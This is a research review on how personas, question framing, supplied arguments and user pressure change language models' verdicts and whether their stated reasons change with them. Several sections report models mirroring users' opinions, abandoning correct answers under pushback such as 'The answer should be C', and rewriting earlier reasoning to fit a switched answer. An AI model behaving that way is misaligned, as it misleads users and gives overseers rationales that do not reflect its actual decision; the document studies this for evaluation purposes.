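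Not all of that movement can be attributed to the persona. An instruction to reread the question, which contains no role or stance, produced a standard deviation nearly as large, at 0.092. Some of the movement probably comes from adding any extra sentence, and some may be noise between runs. The persona does seem to make forecasts more decisive, since rereading left their distance from 50% at 13.3 points.

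The warning about overconfidence told the models to consider uncertainties carefully, which is close to telling them to be skeptical. It barely changed the average distance of their forecasts from 50%. The control forecasts were already close to 50%, so the warning had little overconfidence to remove.

### Experts, students and audiences

Consistent with these results, expert personas in *Principled Personas* (2025) usually improved performance or made no significant difference. However, irrelevant details in a persona lowered performance by almost 30 points in some cases. So a model may give the same answers with an expert persona as with none, but still do worse when the persona includes a detail unrelated to the task.

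*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measured the probability a model gave to the correct choice under 16 personas. That probability was on average 0.0027 lower for a student described in negative terms than for personas described in positive ones. With so many measurements, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but a quarter of a percentage point changes an answer only when two options are almost tied. Because this is an average, individual questions may shift more, as they do in the forecasts.

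None of these tests shows whether the reasons changed, but a small informal experiment with GPT-4o suggests they may have. The prompt asked for the probability that AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, would be solved before 2040. It named either a researcher or a policymaker as the audience, and the experimenter ran each version eight times. The probabilities were similar for both audiences, but GPT-4o adapted the content of its reasoning to each. When the prompt added that the model was trying to reassure its audience, the estimates rose by nearly 30%.

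This is only an illustration, because it used one model, one question with no known answer and very few runs, and the comparison of the reasoning was impressionistic. Naming an audience is also different from assigning a persona, since it specifies whom the model should address rather than whom it should be. The contrast with the reassuring version is still suggestive, because reassurance favors a particular answer and "policymaker" doesn't.

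### What the stable cases have in common

Where verdicts changed least across personas, the prompt contained either the correct answer or a strong starting point. *SLMJury* supplied the correct answer, and Iadisernia and Camassa supplied the previous round's forecasts. Such a reference leaves little room for the persona to change the verdict.

A verdict should also be more likely to stay the same when the model is confident, because a shift in log-odds that flips a close call can leave a confident label unchanged. This may be why labels look so much steadier than numerical forecasts, which change with even a small loss of confidence.

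The framings that didn't change verdicts also gave no reason to prefer one answer. For example, "You are an economist" doesn't favor high inflation over low inflation. The lenient teacher persona did favor an answer, because giving partial credit means accepting more solutions.

These conditions tend to occur together, so the existing results can't show which matters most. Running the *SLMJury* personas on the same problems without the answer key would separate the effect of the first condition from the effects of the others. *SLMJury* describes judging without a reference as a distinct and harder task and leaves it for future work.

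### Should a stricter judge change its verdict?

One can argue that an unchanged verdict is correct because tone is not evidence. In the bus-lane case, the survey of 400 commuters provides the same evidence whether the reader is cheerful or doubtful, so the probability that the lanes worked should be the same. A model that changed its answer with the role would give different people different answers to the same factual question. On this view, Qwen3-14B did well, and a user who hoped that "You are a skeptical reviewer" would catch more errors asked for the wrong thing. The argument is hard to dispute for "You are an expert", which changes neither the evidence nor the question.

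The case for keeping the verdict the same is weaker for a "strict" persona, because "strict" may be a request for a higher threshold. Courts treat the threshold as separate from the strength of the evidence. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes how a criminal court must acquit if the prosecution fails to meet a standard such as "beyond a reasonable doubt". A civil court may need only the balance of probabilities, so evidence that is enough there can be too weak for a criminal conviction. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) adds that the choice of standard is a policy matter, which probability theory can't settle. Someone who asks for a strict reviewer may be choosing a higher standard, in which case the verdict should change for claims whose probability falls between the old threshold and the new one.

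How many verdicts should change under a stricter standard depends on the cases. Some guidance comes from ASSEBench, a collection of records of AI agents at work that Weng and colleagues used to test safety judges. Human annotators labeled 1,476 of these records under both a strict and a lenient standard, and Weng and colleagues report that the two labels differ in only about 10% of cases. If human labels are the benchmark, a judge that never changes its verdict isn't following the instruction to be stricter, and one that changes half its verdicts on an ordinary set of cases is changing too many.

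The flip rates in that test, 32% to 71%, are high by this measure, but they don't clearly show that the models were too sensitive overall. Weng and colleagues deliberately filled half their ASSEBench sample with disputed records. If the 200 records in the strict-to-lenient comparison kept that balance, a judge that matched the human labels would have flipped about half its verdicts. The models may still have flipped their verdicts on the wrong records.

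Weng and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026. Rewordings that kept the policy's meaning changed its verdicts no more often than reruns did, so it showed the stability that the first argument requires. Clear cases accounted for 31% of the verdict changes.

### A stricter judge is not always a better one

Signal detection theory, a method for analyzing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates how well a judge tells true claims from false ones from how readily it accepts claims of either kind. Let H be the share of true claims that it accepts and F the share of false claims that it accepts. Then

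d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. The sensitivity, d′, is larger when the judge distinguishes better. The criterion, c, is higher when it is more reluctant to accept anything.

Suppose a judge reads 100 true claims and 100 false ones. With a neutral prompt, it accepts 84 of the true claims and 31 of the false ones. With a skeptical prompt, it accepts 69 of the true claims and 16 of the false ones. It rejects 30 more claims under the skeptical prompt, but gets 153 of the 200 right both times. Its sensitivity (how well it separates true claims from false ones) stays at about 1.5, while its criterion (how reluctant it is to accept a claim) rises from −0.25 to 0.25. The accuracy score doesn't show this shift. When accuracy does change, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that the cause could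 be either sharper discrimination or greater suspicion.

Experiments suggest that instructions usually move a model's criterion (how readily it gives a particular answer) more than its sensitivity (how well it tells cases apart). *Represented but misread* (2026) tested open models, including Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2, with manipulations meant to make them readier to give one answer. In the 14 comparisons where the verdicts had room to move in every condition, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and the sensitivity in only 3. In most of the other 58, the model's answers were already so one-sided in some condition that a shift in its criterion would have been hard to detect. A verdict may therefore look fixed because the model was already saying "yes" to nearly everything.

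Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested an instruction that comes close to raising the standard of proof on seven models, including GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. It told a model to treat a user's unsupported objection as a reason to recheck its answer, and to change the answer only if the recheck or some checkable evidence supported the change. The instruction mainly changed how readily models gave way overall. It improved sensitivity, meaning how much more readily a model gives way when the user is right than when the user is wrong, in only one of the seven.

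### Verdict and reasons in the same test

Very few studies measure the verdict and the rationale together under a persona. *SLMJury* compares its personas only by the judges' accuracy, even in the setting where the judges reasoned first. Iadisernia and Camassa collected only numbers, and Schoenegger and colleagues compared only the forecasts. These three tests used models from 2025 or earlier. The experiments on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna varied policies, user pressure and instructions rather than personas. Collecting both the verdict and the rationale is not difficult, since Yang and colleagues obtained them in a single reply.

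*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested newer models without personas and compared the evidence they listed with the verdicts they gave. Each model listed the evidence for and against a factual claim, then gave a verdict, which could be "conflicting evidence." On claims where that was the correct answer, GPT-5.6 Terra gave a one-sided verdict 27 times, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of its 33 one-sided verdicts. These counts rely on each model's own sorting of the evidence, and some of the opposing items may have been weak. Still, the models often listed objections and then decided as if there were none. A skeptical persona that only adds objections to the rationale could therefore leave the verdict unchanged, even when the objections should have changed it.

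## When does the verdict move, and do the reasons move with it?

Personas can change many verdicts when the task has no answer key. Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, tested this on yes-or-no checks from Netflix's recommendation system, such as whether a text breaks the company's sensitivity guidelines. They took 1,500 personas from a public role-play dataset and had an unnamed frontier model impersonate each one. Under every persona, the model wrote brief reasoning and then its verdict, which the researchers compared with a human annotator's.

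Dong and colleagues scored each persona by macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for "yes" and "no". A label's F1 score falls when the judge applies the label wrongly or misses cases that deserve it, and a perfect judge scores 1. On a sensitivity task, the worst persona scored 0.416 and the best 0.792. On a second task, judging whether the title in a response answers the user's request, scores ran from about 0.33 to 0.65. Dong and colleagues report a standard deviation between runs of less than 0.01, so random variation doesn't explain these gaps. In *SLMJury*, where the judges were given the correct answer, even the most affected judges shifted by only about 12 points of accuracy.

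The best and worst of 1,500 personas overstate the effect of a typical one. On the second task, most personas scored near 0.45, below the 0.51 to 0.52 that the same model scored without a persona. On the first task, it is unclear whether the best persona helped or hurt, because Dong and colleagues had two sensitivity tasks and don't specify which one they used. Without a persona, the model scored about 0.90 on one and 0.62 on the other, and the best persona's score falls clearly between them.

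The lowest scores may come from personas that gave nearly the same answer to everything. A judge that always answers "no" gets a macro-F1 of 0.33 if the two labels are equally common, and about 0.42 if 71% of the correct answers are "no". These are almost exactly the two lowest scores. The paper doesn't give the label shares, so the match could be a coincidence. But this explanation would fit the earlier finding that instructions mostly change how readily a model gives an answer.

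Dong and colleagues offer a different explanation, that each persona brings a style of reasoning that may or may not suit the guidelines. Their experiment can't establish this because each persona changed the reasoning and the verdict together, and they did not compare the reasoning texts. Running the same personas without written reasoning would show whether the reasoning matters.

### Questions that name an answer

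The wording of a question can also suggest an answer without assigning any role. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, measured this with 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and household robotics. In one legal case, a person wants to bring a small claims action against a national chain whose local branch has closed. The correct category is "courts", and "consumer" is one of the wrong options. The neutral question asks which of four categories fits, and the biased versions work at three levels:

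- At the root level, the question names one option, as in "Is this a consumer question?"
- At the propositional level, the question comes with a premise that favors one option, such as the user's dissatisfaction with the store.
- At the global level, the premise comes first and the question also names an option.

The premises only stress details already in the case, so they count as framing. Kim and colleagues tested nine open models, always taking the most probable token. The table shows accuracy on the multiple-choice questions at the root level.

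| Model | Question names the correct option | Question names a wrong option | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% | 60.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.5% | 41.3% | 43.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 6.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% | 60.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.5% | 19.2 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 79.7% | 44.0% | 35.7 |
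| Phi-4 (14B) | 70.3% | 55.0% | 15.3 |

The flip rate between the two wordings is at least as large as the gap, so at least 60% of Gemma 3 4B's verdicts depended on which option the question named. On the neutral question, the nine models were right 55% to 62% of the time, so the small models' scores near 90% mostly reflect agreement with a correct hint. Hints changed the larger models' accuracy less, whether they were helpful or misleading.

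Adding a premise to a question that already named an option changed little. The results for a premise alone are hard to trust because accuracy was higher with premises meant to mislead (67% to 85%) than with the neutral question. In the paper's yes-or-no example of this condition, the question still names the correct category. If the multiple-choice questions do the same, they also hint at the right answer.

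The benchmark also has yes-or-no questions, half of them negated, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" The models' average accuracy on these was 52% to 61%, where guessing would give 50%, so they could barely handle the format. No model got every version of any case right, but this is weaker evidence because each case has about 63 versions. A model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 63 right only 53% of the time.

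In the robotics cases, GPT-4.1 mini planned household tasks in a simulator. Across all three levels, it completed 55% of the work when the instruction hinted at the right approach and 52% when it hinted at a wrong one. None of these tests shows whether the reasons changed. Kim and colleagues limited answers to 8 or 16 tokens, which is too short to include reasons.

### "Should" and "should not"

Negation gives a stricter test, because a model that agrees an action is right should disagree that it is wrong. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) applied this test to 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Sixteen models each had to agree or disagree with four proposals, 30 times per proposal at a temperature of 0.7. Elkins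 and Chun counted a response as endorsing the action if the model agreed with an affirmative proposal or disagreed with a negated one. The table pools results from all 14 dilemmas but shows the proposals as worded for the robbery.

| Proposal | Four small open models | Eight US commercial models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| He should not rob the store | 77% | 34% | 21% |
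| He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store | 100% | 57% | 44% |

The small models, which have 1 to 4 billion parameters, disagreed with 76% of the "should" proposals and 77% of the "should not" proposals. Disagreeing with a "should not" proposal counts as supporting the action, so their support seems to triple when the proposal becomes negative. A simpler description is that they rejected most proposals, whether the wording was positive or negative. The proposal in the last row also includes the question of whether the man should save his daughter, so its 100% isn't purely an effect of negation, as Elkins and Chun note.

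For the commercial models, larger movements in opposite directions partly cancel out in the averages. From the first proposal to the second, the US models' endorsement of the robbery rose from 40% to 98%. In the medical dilemmas, endorsement by commercial models fell from 41% to 7%. All 16 models' verdicts varied more across the four proposals than random sampling could explain, and setting the temperature to zero did not make them more stable.

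Some of this movement disappears when people read the full answers. Two annotators read 198 answers and coded each for the position it took. Of the 102 that had been counted as endorsements, 39 did not support the action, and 25 of those 39 argued against it. Averaged over the 16 models, the share of answers counted as endorsements rises from about 28% with "should" to 42% with "should not", but the estimate of actual support based on the annotators' coding falls from 34% to 26%. The estimate for "should" is rough because about three quarters of the coded answers were to negated proposals, but the result casts doubt on even the direction of the average effect.

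### Different verdicts with much the same reasons

In 26 of the 198 coded answers (13.1%), the verdict contradicted the explanation. For example, a model might disagree with the statement that the man should not rob the store, then explain why robbing it would be wrong. The small open models gave 66 of the coded answers, including 21 of the 26 with contradictions.

The format probably contributed to the flipped label. Each model had to give its decision before its reasoning, and the prompt never defined what "agree" meant. A model could have written "disagree" to mean that it disagreed with robbery. In that case, the rationale reflects its judgment better than the label does, and the flipped label is a reporting error. This is one reason to ask whether a rationale is post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after settling on a verdict.

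A persona can also change a model's labels more than it changes the evidence the model cites for them. Yang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B label 500 social media posts in character, using 21 personas that each specified one attribute, such as an age, a religion or a political view. To score the rationales, they measured how much the words each model listed overlapped with those human annotators had marked. They also measured how closely the personas agreed with one another, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

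According to the paper's summary, personas improved the labels and worsened the rationales, but the results differ by model. For Mistral-Medium, 11 of the 21 personas brought the labels significantly closer to the human ones. On a scale where "normal" is 0, "offensive" is 1 and "hate speech" is 2, its average error fell from 0.72 with no persona to 0.55 with an atheist persona. For Qwen3-32B, 16 personas made the labels significantly worse. No persona significantly improved the choice of rationale words in any model, and several made it worse for Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B.

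These two measures also cover different posts. The label scores include all 500, 301 of them normal, while the word scores include only the 199 that people found offensive or hateful. All three models labeled too many posts offensive or hateful, but did so less under the personas with the best label scores. A model that simply became less likely to flag posts would gain mainly on the normal ones, where Yang and colleagues did not score its choice of words. Its labels could therefore improve without it getting better at picking out the words that support them.

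The agreement between personas is more direct evidence that verdict and rationale can vary separately. Mistral-Medium's political personas had an alpha of only 0.57 on labels but 0.75 on the marked words, so they often reached different verdicts while marking much the same evidence. In other groups, such as age or religion, Mistral-Medium's personas agreed closely on both labels (0.83 to 0.89) and words (0.78 to 0.83). GPT-OSS-120B's personas also agreed closely on both, at 0.81 to 0.86 for labels and 0.71 to 0.76 for words. Qwen3-32B's personas agreed less, but it is hard to separate their influence from noise without knowing how well one persona agrees with itself across runs.

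Whether the reasons changed depends on the measure. Mistral-Medium's reasoning scored 86.5 for ease of reading when the persona had no formal education and 28.3 when it had higher education, on a scale where higher scores mean simpler text. The model's verdicts and the evidence it cited changed far less. Personas that differed in education had an alpha of 0.84 on labels and 0.78 on the words marked as evidence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these words, which the model itself reports, may not reflect what influenced the label.

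*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared whole reasoning texts. Models received factual questions along with a document that contained a wrong answer. The wrong answer was the same in both versions of the prompt, but the document's reliability was framed differently. In one version, the model had already answered when the user presented the document as a source they had found. In the other, the prompt asked the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The comparison used the 100 most obscure questions and eight model settings, including GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

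In 71 cases, a model followed the document in one version and resisted it in the other. Jeripity Venkata measured the cosine similarity between the two chains of thought, which is 1 when their numerical representations point in the same direction. Pairs with opposite answers averaged 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs with matching answers and 0.140 for pairs from unrelated questions. The reasoning therefore changed only slightly more when the answer changed than when it didn't.

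In one example, the document calls Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said in both answers that Seki was an astronomer, co-discovered a comet and taught guitar. It followed the document in one answer, allowing that another Tsutomu Seki might be a politician, but in the other it rejected the claim as inconsistent with what it knew. The two texts had a similarity of 0.916.

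This pair also shows the measure's main weakness. Most of each text is background about Seki, so the final sentences, which justify the answers, hardly affect the score even though they differ. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" to keep stock wording from driving the result. But when a model has to choose between a document and its own memory, those phrases state much of the reason. His results therefore show that models recite the same background for opposite answers, but not that they give the same reasons.

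GPT-4o was the exception, with similarity 0.132 lower in its 12 pairs of opposite answers than in its matching pairs (95% interval 0.077 to 0.188). In the five pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, GPT-4o stated specific facts, such as a person's birthplace, when the user presented the document after a first answer, but expressed uncertainty when the prompt asked it to rely on its own knowledge. No other model had a reliable difference, but each contributed only 3 to 13 pairs, too few to rule one out.

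The models in this test reasoned before answering, and their answers rarely contradicted their reasoning. A search of 2,263 answers that followed the document confirmed only one whose reasoning had concluded that the document was wrong. That rate is far below the 13.1% that Elkins and Chun found when the decision came first. The order may partly explain the difference, but the studies used different models, and a search can miss conflicts that a careful reader would catch.

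### Supplying an argument instead of a stance

An argument gives the model something to weigh, so a change of verdict may be reasonable. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) kept the question neutral and varied only the accompanying arguments. They took 107 debates from Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website, including whether to take down historic statues and whether golf is a sport, along with human-written arguments for each side. Models chose a position after seeing no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. They ran each combination 15 times under each of six neutral wordings.

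Some verdicts reversed almost completely depending on which arguments the model was given. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on removing statues when it had no arguments. It favored removal in every run when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal in 97.2% of runs when given only arguments against. A single dissenting argument could also change the verdict. Llama 3.1 405B judged the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, negatively in every run when given only opposing arguments, but in only 6.7% of runs when one supporting argument was added.

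Such cases are not typical. Triedman and Shmatikov score each model's open-mindedness from 0 to 100, counting a change only if the majority answer flips. A model scores 100 only if it reverses under every set of arguments, including those that support its original view. A model that reversed completely whenever most arguments opposed it, and never otherwise, would score about 33, as far as the weights can be reconstructed. The five models tested on all 107 issues scored between 5.2 and 7.1. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, the model's position was nearly fixed from the start, with at least 95% of its answers without arguments on the same side.

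Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, ran a similar test on 62 political propositions with supporting and opposing arguments written by GPT-4. Four models rated each proposition from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement, ten times with varied wording. On average, an argument moved the rating by 0.48 to 1.44 points, depending on the model and on whether the argument came with the question or after a first answer. These averages ignore direction, and no rerun baseline shows how much of the movement is noise. The mean ratings show which way the models moved when the argument came with the question:

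| Model | No argument | Supporting argument | Opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | 0.39 | −1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | 0.79 | −0.58 |

Most of the changes went in the direction of the argument, but supporting arguments did not move DeepSeek-R1, and opposing arguments made Llama 3.2 slightly more favorable. The effect also varied widely by proposition. The models hardly moved on whether the state has any business in the bedrooms of consenting adults, but readily changed their answers on whether punishment should matter more than rehabilitation.

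Kaur interprets the shifts as a sign of sycophancy, but the experiment doesn't distinguish sycophancy from persuasion by the arguments, which would also produce shifts. Neither study compared rationales. Kaur asked the models for their reasoning but analyzed only the ratings, and Triedman and Shmatikov extracted only the position.

### What makes a verdict easier to move

Closeness to the threshold is the best-supported explanation for when a verdict moves, at least where users apply pressure. In Huang and Zhang's test, a user's opposing opinion moved models much more on scenarios where their answers had already varied. Jeripity Venkata's results also support this explanation. On the obscure questions, models that followed the false document rated their confidence at 2.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.42 for those that resisted it. But the models gave these ratings after reading the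 document and reasoning about it, so the ratings may describe a decision they had already reached. The role of closeness is an inference for personas and question wording.

Personas may move verdicts more on subjective tasks, but the evidence is only suggestive. Besides the hate-speech posts, Yang and colleagues tested common-sense questions and film reviews, using personas that combined an age, a gender and an ethnicity. On these two tasks, the labels that GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-Medium gave under different personas agreed with an alpha of 0.93 to 0.98. On the posts, alpha was only 0.83 to 0.87, even though the personas differed in just one of those attributes. Qwen3-32B had a larger drop, from at least 0.84 to at most 0.66. However, the tasks also differ in their labels and probably in difficulty, so these drops can't be attributed to subjectivity alone. Nor can the contrast between the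 stable judges in *SLMJury* and the movable one at Netflix, since those studies used different models, personas and tasks. Isolating the effect of subjectivity would require comparing equally difficult items on which people agree to different degrees.

Kim and colleagues tested model size, and in all four model families the larger models depended less on the option that a question named. Outside such comparisons, a model's strength is a poor predictor of how much framing changes its verdict. Elkins and Chun measured the difference between each model's highest and lowest endorsement across the four proposals. It was 0.18 for GPT-5.1 but 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5, close to the 0.77 for Gemma 3 4B. Reasoning before answering may matter as much as size, since the difference for Grok 4.1 was 0.20 with its reasoning mode and 0.47 without. The frontier model in the Netflix study changed its verdicts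 widely when given personas, perhaps because a capable model is better at playing them.

Kim and colleagues also say their biased questions contain presuppositions, but this is only loosely true. "Is this a consumer question?" suggests an answer without assuming it, whereas "Why is this a consumer question?" takes the answer for granted. In the experiments, naming a wrong option lowered accuracy in most of the nine models. It is plausible that a real presupposition would move verdicts further, but the experiments did not test this.

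Giving a model new arguments clearly changes its verdicts compared with giving it none. Whether arguments change verdicts more than framing does can only be inferred, because neither Triedman and Shmatikov nor Kaur tried a skeptical instruction or a persona on the same issues. Comparing across studies gives no clear answer either, since merely naming an option changed most of Gemma 3 4B's verdicts. Some of the effect of arguments may not even depend on what they claim. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control in 83.3% of runs without arguments, but never refused when the prompt contained arguments, even equal numbers on both sides. A test of how much content matters would need to add three things separately to the same neutral question: a real argument, an instruction to be skeptical, and an irrelevant passage as long as the argument.

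## Is the model obeying an instruction, pleasing the user or changing its mind?

When a model changes its verdict on the bus lanes from "supported" to "not supported", the new label doesn't show why. The model may be following an instruction, producing the kind of text the prompt asks for whether or not it would otherwise give that answer. It may be sycophantic, shifting toward the user because the user seemed to doubt the claim. Or the prompt may have contained a good objection, such as the lack of a comparison city, and the model may have revised its verdict on the merits. Only a revision on the merits gives the user new information about the bus lanes.

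Each explanation has its own test. The tester can check for instruction-following by dropping the role and asking for the model's own verdict, and for sycophancy by reversing the user's stated opinion while leaving the rest of the prompt alone. To check whether the objection itself changed the model's mind, the tester supplies it as plain text, without assigning a role or suggesting that the user agrees with it. The table shows the verdict each test should produce if the change to "not supported" had a single cause.

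| Test | Instruction-following | Sycophancy | Revision on the merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the role and ask again | "Supported" | "Not supported", while the user's doubt remains in the conversation | "Not supported" |
| Reverse the user's opinion | "Not supported" | "Supported" | "Not supported" |
| Give the objection without a speaker | "Supported" | "Supported" | "Not supported" |

Several causes can act at once, and each test then shows a partial shift. The test without a speaker can show that the text of the objection was enough to change the verdict, but a bad objection might have done the same. The tester should therefore include some bad objections, which ought not to change the verdict.

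### Reversing the user's opinion

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al.) and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al.) showed in 2023 that models trained to follow instructions tend to match a user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy. Nogueira and colleagues tested 13 newer assistants for the same tendency by changing which side the user took. Their 38 topics, in Brazilian Portuguese, included settled science and contested politics. In separate five-turn conversations on each topic, Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who agreed with a claim, one who disagreed and one who was undecided. They counted an assistant as mirroring the user on a topic if its last reply supported the claim with the agreeing user and opposed it with the disagreeing one.

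The test had two versions, one in which the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion and one in which the user argued without ever asking. The median assistant mirrored the user on 50.0% of topics when asked and on 78.9% when the user argued. The paper's abstract describes this as an increase of two to three times, but the medians differ by a factor of 1.6, and the rate at least doubled in only two of the 13 assistants, Gemini 3.1 Pro (from 21.1% to 86.8%) and Llama 4 Maverick (from 34.2% to 94.7%). Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed low in both versions, at 5.3% and 7.9%, and Kimi K2 mirrored less when the user argued (23.7%) than when asked (31.6%).

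Random variation can't explain rates this high, because it would make assistants oppose whichever side the user took just as often as they agreed with it. When the user argued, 10 of the 13 assistants never showed that opposing pattern on any topic.

Some of the mirroring may not have been sycophancy, because reversing the user's opinion also changed the arguments the assistants received. When the user only argued, the model that classified the replies looked for concessions instead of stated opinions, so it could count an assistant as agreeing for granting a strong point. The 78.9% therefore mixes deference with persuasion. To separate them, a test would have to give the assistant either a user's opinion with no argument or an argument that isn't presented as a user's.

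### The same argument with and without a user

*Challenging the Evaluator* tested both. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, logic and everyday knowledge, writing out their reasoning first. For each question in the test, the researchers took the reasoning of another model that had reached a different answer. In the follow-up condition, the user's next message presented this reasoning. In the side-by-side condition, a single prompt contained the question and both answers, and the model had to choose the more accurate one. The original answer was correct in about half the cases. The table shows how often each model adopted the opposing answer.

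| Model | All cases: follow-up | All cases: side by side | Original answer correct: follow-up | Original answer correct: side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 80.3% | 43.4% |
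| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% | 35.5% |
| Average | 56.1% | 43.6% | 45.2% | 31.1% |

Seven of the eight models adopted the counterargument more often when it came as a follow-up, although the overall differences for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini are not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini adopted it less often. The gaps are largest in the three Llama models, at 24 to 30 percentage points.

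Since the argument was the same in both conditions, the average gap of 12.5 points must come from the way the models received it. One difference in format counts against the finding, because the follow-up let a model choose any of the options, including a third one, while the comparison offered only the two competing answers. But the follow-up message was a formal request to "assess the following reasoning", with no statement that the user believed it, so the gap may understate how far models give way to a user who states an opinion.

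In the side-by-side condition, models adopted the opposing answer 43.6% of the time with no user pushing for it, so much of the switching in the follow-up condition probably didn't depend on the user. The same is true of the reversals Triedman and Shmatikov found with unattributed debate arguments. Some of the switching was still unjustified, since models gave up correct answers 31.1% of the time even in the side-by-side condition.

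Models changed their answers more often in conversation, but the changes were no better. Compared with the side-by-side condition, the follow-up made models abandon correct answers more often by about 14 percentage points and wrong answers by about 11. In signal detection terms, it mostly shifted the criterion, the models' threshold for changing an answer. Someone who wants to know whether a counterargument is good would do better to start a new conversation and ask for a side-by-side comparison.

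The researchers also challenged the models with only a different answer letter. When a formal prompt presented the letter for assessment, the models adopted it 24.1% of the time on average. "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" raised the rate to 53.8%, and "The answer should be C" raised it to 84.5%. After that last prompt, models that had answered correctly gave up their answer 75.7% of the time.

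None of these challenges contains an argument, so the strength of the arguments can't explain why the model changes its answer more often for some than for others. Sycophancy need not explain all of the difference either. A model may treat "The answer should be C" as a correction to enter, and print "C" simply to comply. GPT-4.1, for example, adopted the user's letter in 21.6% of cases when the user said "I think" and in 64.3% when the user said what the answer should be. Asking a further question after the change, such as which option is most likely to be correct, would help to distinguish compliance from deference.

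The quality of the reasoning had some influence too. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 319 pairs of arguments on a 25-point scale. When a model changed its answer, the counterargument scored 0.89 points higher on average than the model's original reasoning. When it kept its answer, the original reasoning scored 2.58 points higher on average. Both gaps are small compared with the spread between pairs, which was about 7 points.

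*Challenging the Evaluator* reports that the models seldom apologized when they gave way, and instead distorted or discarded their earlier reasoning to fit the new answer. The paper gives no count of how often this happened. If the observation is right, the models in these cases changed their answer first and their reasons afterward, and someone who read only the second rationale would not notice that pressure had produced it.

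### An answer the model treats as its own

A follow-up also differs from a fresh comparison because it shows the model its own earlier answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers computed its confidence from the scores it gave the two options. A second prompt then presented an answer from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and asked for a final choice. The researchers had invented this other model, so they could set its answer and accuracy freely. Gemma's original answer stayed visible in half the conditions and was replaced with "xx" in the other half.

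Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its original answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. When the original answer was visible and the prompt contained no advice, Gemma never changed its answer.

The researchers then told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. The effect disappeared: Gemma changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. So the bias depended on whose answer it appeared to be. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their own answers more often when those answers were visible than when they were hidden.

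This bias complicates asking the model again outside the role. Suppose a model has obeyed "Argue against this claim" and written "not supported". If the tester then asks for its own verdict in the same conversation, the model may repeat "not supported" because that answer appears as its own, and the tester would mistake the repetition for a change of judgment. Starting a new conversation without the model's arguments avoids the bias but only repeats the original neutral test. It would be better for the tester to paste the arguments into a new conversation and attribute them to someone else, or to no one.

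Kumaran and colleagues also compared Gemma with an ideal reasoner, which gives a standard for revision on the merits. Let p be the initial confidence in an answer and a the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser chooses the other option, Bayes' rule gives the new confidence as

p′ = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

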